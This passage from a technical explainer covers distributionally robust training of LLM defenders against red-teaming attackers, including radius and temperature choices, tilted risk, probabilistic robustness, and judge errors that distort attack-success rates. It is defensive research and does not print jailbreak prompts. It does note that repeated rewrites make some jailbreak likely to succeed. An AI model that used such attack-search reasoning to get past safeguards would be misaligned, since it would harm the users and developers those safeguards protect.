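During training, the recomputed $\lambda$ dropped quickly, while the learned one moved slowly. As losses shrink, a fixed radius requires the temperature $\lambda$ to fall, and a slowly learned $\lambda$ can't fall fast enough. For CAT on Llama-3-8B, the learning rate for $\lambda$ was only 0.00001. The gradient that lowers $\lambda$ can't exceed the radius, which was 0.55 in that run, so lowering $\lambda$ by 1 would take at least 180,000 steps. The learned temperature therefore probably stayed nearly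 constant in that run.

### Why a larger radius can produce a worse defender

For a fixed defender, the worst case in a larger ball is by definition at least as bad. WARDEN's curve instead compares defenders trained on balls of different sizes, and training on a larger ball produced a defender that failed more often on the same test. The researchers suspect that strong reweighting puts too much emphasis on a few examples, which can do damage in at least three ways.

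One is a loss of data. A weighted average over $n$ prompts is about as precise as a plain average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)^2]}$$

prompts, where $r=q/p$ is the likelihood ratio. With 1,000 prompts drawn from $p$, the effective number is about 980 at $\tau=1$ but only 72 at $\tau=0.2$. About ten copies of C then carry 37 per cent of the weight, and the defender may memorise their wording instead of learning what makes them harmful. Small minibatches add a further problem, because most batches of eight contain no copy of C, and a ball around such a batch can't give C any weight.

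Lowering $\tau$ also gives more weight to scoring errors, such as the mislabelled chemistry question in the section on f-divergence balls. Suppose the judge wrongly gives a loss of 1 to one in a hundred instances of prompt A. These errors make up 0.9 per cent of the data. They receive 2 per cent of the weight at $\tau=1$ and 35 per cent at $\tau=0.2$, which is more than C receives.

Experiments on classifiers support this. *DORO* (2021) found that DRO methods had lower and less stable accuracy than average-loss training, even on the worst groups. It cleaned the training data by repeatedly training an ordinary model and deleting the 200 examples with the highest loss. DRO became stable and accurate on the cleaned data, and adding new outliers undid the improvement. *Contextures* (2025), which describes the same procedure, reports that label noise hardly affected average-loss training but badly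 degraded two DRO methods. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also warns that many f-divergence sets amplify outliers.

Deleting high-loss examples is a poor remedy for red-teaming, though, because it would delete C along with the judge's mistakes. Loss alone can't distinguish a rare jailbreak from a scoring error. A developer can instead have people check the most heavily weighted prompts, which are few because the weights are concentrated.

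The third problem is capacity. Suppose that lowering the loss on C by 0.1 raises the loss on B by 0.2, because both depend on the same parameters. This change lowers the weighted loss at $\tau=0.2$ by only 0.004, but it raises the average loss under $p$ by 0.017, more than a fifth of its original value. If the model can't learn to refuse C at all, the updates for C disturb the rest of its behaviour with no benefit. Learned adversaries reduce these problems but don't eliminate the drop in average performance, as RP-DRO's lower average accuracy showed.

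### Three controls that are easy to confuse

Papers on adversarial fine-tuning often use the same Greek letter for several different coefficients. Three of these coefficients affect the balance between safety and ordinary performance, each in a different way.

The attacker's temperature sets how far the attacker's prompts can move from its reference generator. In the four-prompt example, lowering the temperature from a very high value to 0.2 raises D's share of the training prompts from 0.20 to 0.94. The temperature therefore determines which failures the defender encounters in training.

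The defender's own KL penalty limits how far its answers can move from those of its starting model. Suppose that model refuses D once in a thousand attempts, and that a refusal earns 1 more than compliance. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the best defender multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{1/\beta}$. It refuses D 96 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.1$, 13 per cent at $\beta=0.2$, and less than 1 per cent at $\beta=0.5$. These optimal rates don't change if the attacker writes D more often, so even the strongest attacker couldn't make the defender at $\beta=0.5$ safe on D. A developer who sees persistent failures under a heavy penalty could easily blame the attacker by mistake.

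AdvGame uses a coefficient of 0.1 for both penalties, but the two coefficients limit different things. Wang and colleagues combine a similar pair in one formula, with a coefficient that ties the model to a reference model and a temperature that reweights the training pairs. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* combines its radius with a loss that already keeps the CAPO defender near the original model.

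The remaining control is the share of ordinary prompts in the training mixture. If half of the prompts come from $p$ and half from the tilted distribution at $\tau=0.2$, the mixture lies 0.41 nats from $p$, compared with 1.11 for the tilted half alone. Adding ordinary prompts therefore weakens the reweighting, much as a smaller radius would. Unlike any change of radius, it can also bring in harmless requests that the adversarial data lacks, so that training rewards the defender for continuing to answer them.

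An experiment that changes two of these controls at once can't show which one mattered. Raising $\beta$ and adding ordinary prompts both tend to preserve helpfulness, but only raising $\beta$ also preserves the starting model's unsafe answers.

### Tilted risk

A ball isn't the only way to move between average and worst case. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, minimise the tilted risk

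$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{t\,\ell(x_i)}\Big).$$

The tilted risk approaches the average loss as $t$ approaches zero and the largest loss as $t$ grows. For positive $t$ it equals the KL-penalised problem with $\tau=1/t$, so it is equivalent to the fixed-temperature method. It is lower than the expected loss under the tilted distribution because it subtracts the KL penalty. At $\tau=0.2$ in the four-prompt example, the tilted risk is 0.18 and the expected loss is 0.40, so a paper that reported one as the other would be wrong by a factor of about two.

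Li and colleagues prove that, for a class of simple models, a small increase in $t$ reduces the variance of the losses. Increasing $t$ also makes optimisation harder, because the curvature of the objective can grow in proportion to $t$. With one example per update, the method reduces to ordinary training because the logarithm cancels the exponential. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) studies a version for such updates and uses a learning rate a hundred times smaller for positive tilts than for ordinary training.

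Negative values of $t$ instead reduce the weight of high-loss examples. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, analyse this case as a defence against outliers and use their error bounds to choose the tilt from the data. Wang and colleagues also give high-loss examples less weight. They train on labels that a model assigns by majority vote among its own answers, and they favour the training pairs that the model already ranks in agreement with those labels. Both this work and WARDEN call their exponential weights "distributionally robust", although WARDEN gives high-loss examples more weight.

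Positive and negative tilt can be combined. Li and colleagues extend the method to tilt at two levels for data with both noisy labels and unbalanced classes. In red-teaming, a positive tilt across categories of harm could give neglected categories more weight, while a negative tilt within each category could limit the influence of misjudged prompts. The negative tilt would also reduce the weight of a rare jailbreak that works, so this combination suits a developer who worries more about the judge's errors than about isolated attacks.

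### Probabilistic robustness

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the worst case differently, by requiring the model to handle most perturbations of each input rather than all of them. For each input, they take the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of random perturbations, and then average these values over the inputs. Unlike a temperature, the tolerance $\alpha$ has a direct meaning, as the largest fraction of an input's perturbations on which the loss may exceed the value taken for that input.

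They proved that in a simple classification problem with many dimensions, this kind of robustness reduces ordinary accuracy by almost nothing for any positive tolerance, while robustness to every perturbation causes a reduction that doesn't vanish. Their results on CIFAR-10 images, all in percentages, show what they gained and gave up. The last column gives the share of images that the classifier got right under at least 99 per cent of random perturbations.

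| Training | Unaltered images | Worst-case attack | 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 94.4 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| Tilted risk | 93.2 | 8.9 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.4 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| Probabilistic robustness | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |

The method did best on random perturbations and kept nearly all the ordinary accuracy, but it gave no protection against an attacker who searches for a perturbation that works. For prompts, the random perturbations could be rewrites from a reference generator. If one rewrite in a hundred succeeds, the defender meets a tolerance of 0.01, yet a person who tries 300 rewrites has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. This standard may be reasonable for accidental failures with ordinary users, but it is weak for jailbreaks.

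The practical algorithm also has a slightly different objective from the definition. Since the quantile is hard to optimise, Robey and colleagues minimise an upper bound, the CVaR over perturbations. With the reference generator in the four-prompt example and a tolerance of 0.2, the definition excludes D and gives a loss of 0.30. The CVaR is the average loss over exactly the excluded fifth, which is 1, so training on the bound would concentrate on D.

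### Choosing and reporting a radius

A developer can start from a shift that is easy to describe and convert it to nats. For each radius, the table shows how common a kind of prompt can become if it starts at 1 per cent of the data, and how high a 5 per cent failure rate can rise if every answer is either safe or unsafe.

| Radius (nats) | A 1% kind of prompt can reach | A 5% failure rate can reach |
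|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 38% |
| 1 | 36% | 56% |

A developer can use past logs to estimate a scale for the radius. If the developer sorts prompts into categories, the KL divergence between one month's category frequencies and the next month's is a lower bound on the divergence between the full prompt distributions. This estimate can't account for a category that has never occurred.

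The next step is to train at several radii, including zero, and compare the results on held-out prompts. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, warn against choosing by average performance alone. In a portfolio problem with only 50 months of data, every degree of robustness lowered the average result, so choosing by the average would have meant using no robustness at all. Yet one setting cut the variance by 42 per cent while lowering expected utility by only 0.07 per cent. They recommend resampling the data to estimate the mean and variance at each setting, then choosing a setting that greatly reduces the variance but barely lowers the mean.

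They also criticise the habit of sizing the set to contain the true distribution with 90 or 95 per cent confidence. In the portfolio problem, these levels gave overly cautious decisions, and they have no necessary connection to good performance on new data. Their theory covers smooth, concave problems and small amounts of robustness, so for language models it supports the procedure more than any particular number. For a defender, the comparison should include both attack success and compliance with harmless requests at every radius, because WARDEN's results on Zephyr-7B show that attack success alone can be badly misleading.

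Gotoh and colleagues describe another approach that suits safety decisions, which is to fix the highest acceptable loss and find the largest radius at which the worst-case loss stays below it. With a limit of 0.15, the original defender in the four-prompt example passes up to a radius of 0.11, or 0.31 after the repair of C. This maximum radius can be used to compare defenders even if they trained at different radii.

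A radius is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the distribution at the centre, the divergence and its direction, the scale of the loss, and whether the ball surrounds the whole dataset or each minibatch. If the developer fixed a temperature, the report should give the divergence reached at several points in training. For an attacker, the average of $\log q(x\mid s)-\log g(x\mid s)$ over its own prompts estimates this divergence. The report should also include the defender's KL penalty, the share of ordinary prompts, and the effective number of samples.

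Test results should include the number of test prompts, the spread between training runs and the judge's error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much the judge's errors can matter. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its attempts, so more attempts produce more false alarms. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. A developer who chose a radius using the uncorrected rates could have tuned the defender to the judge's mistakes.
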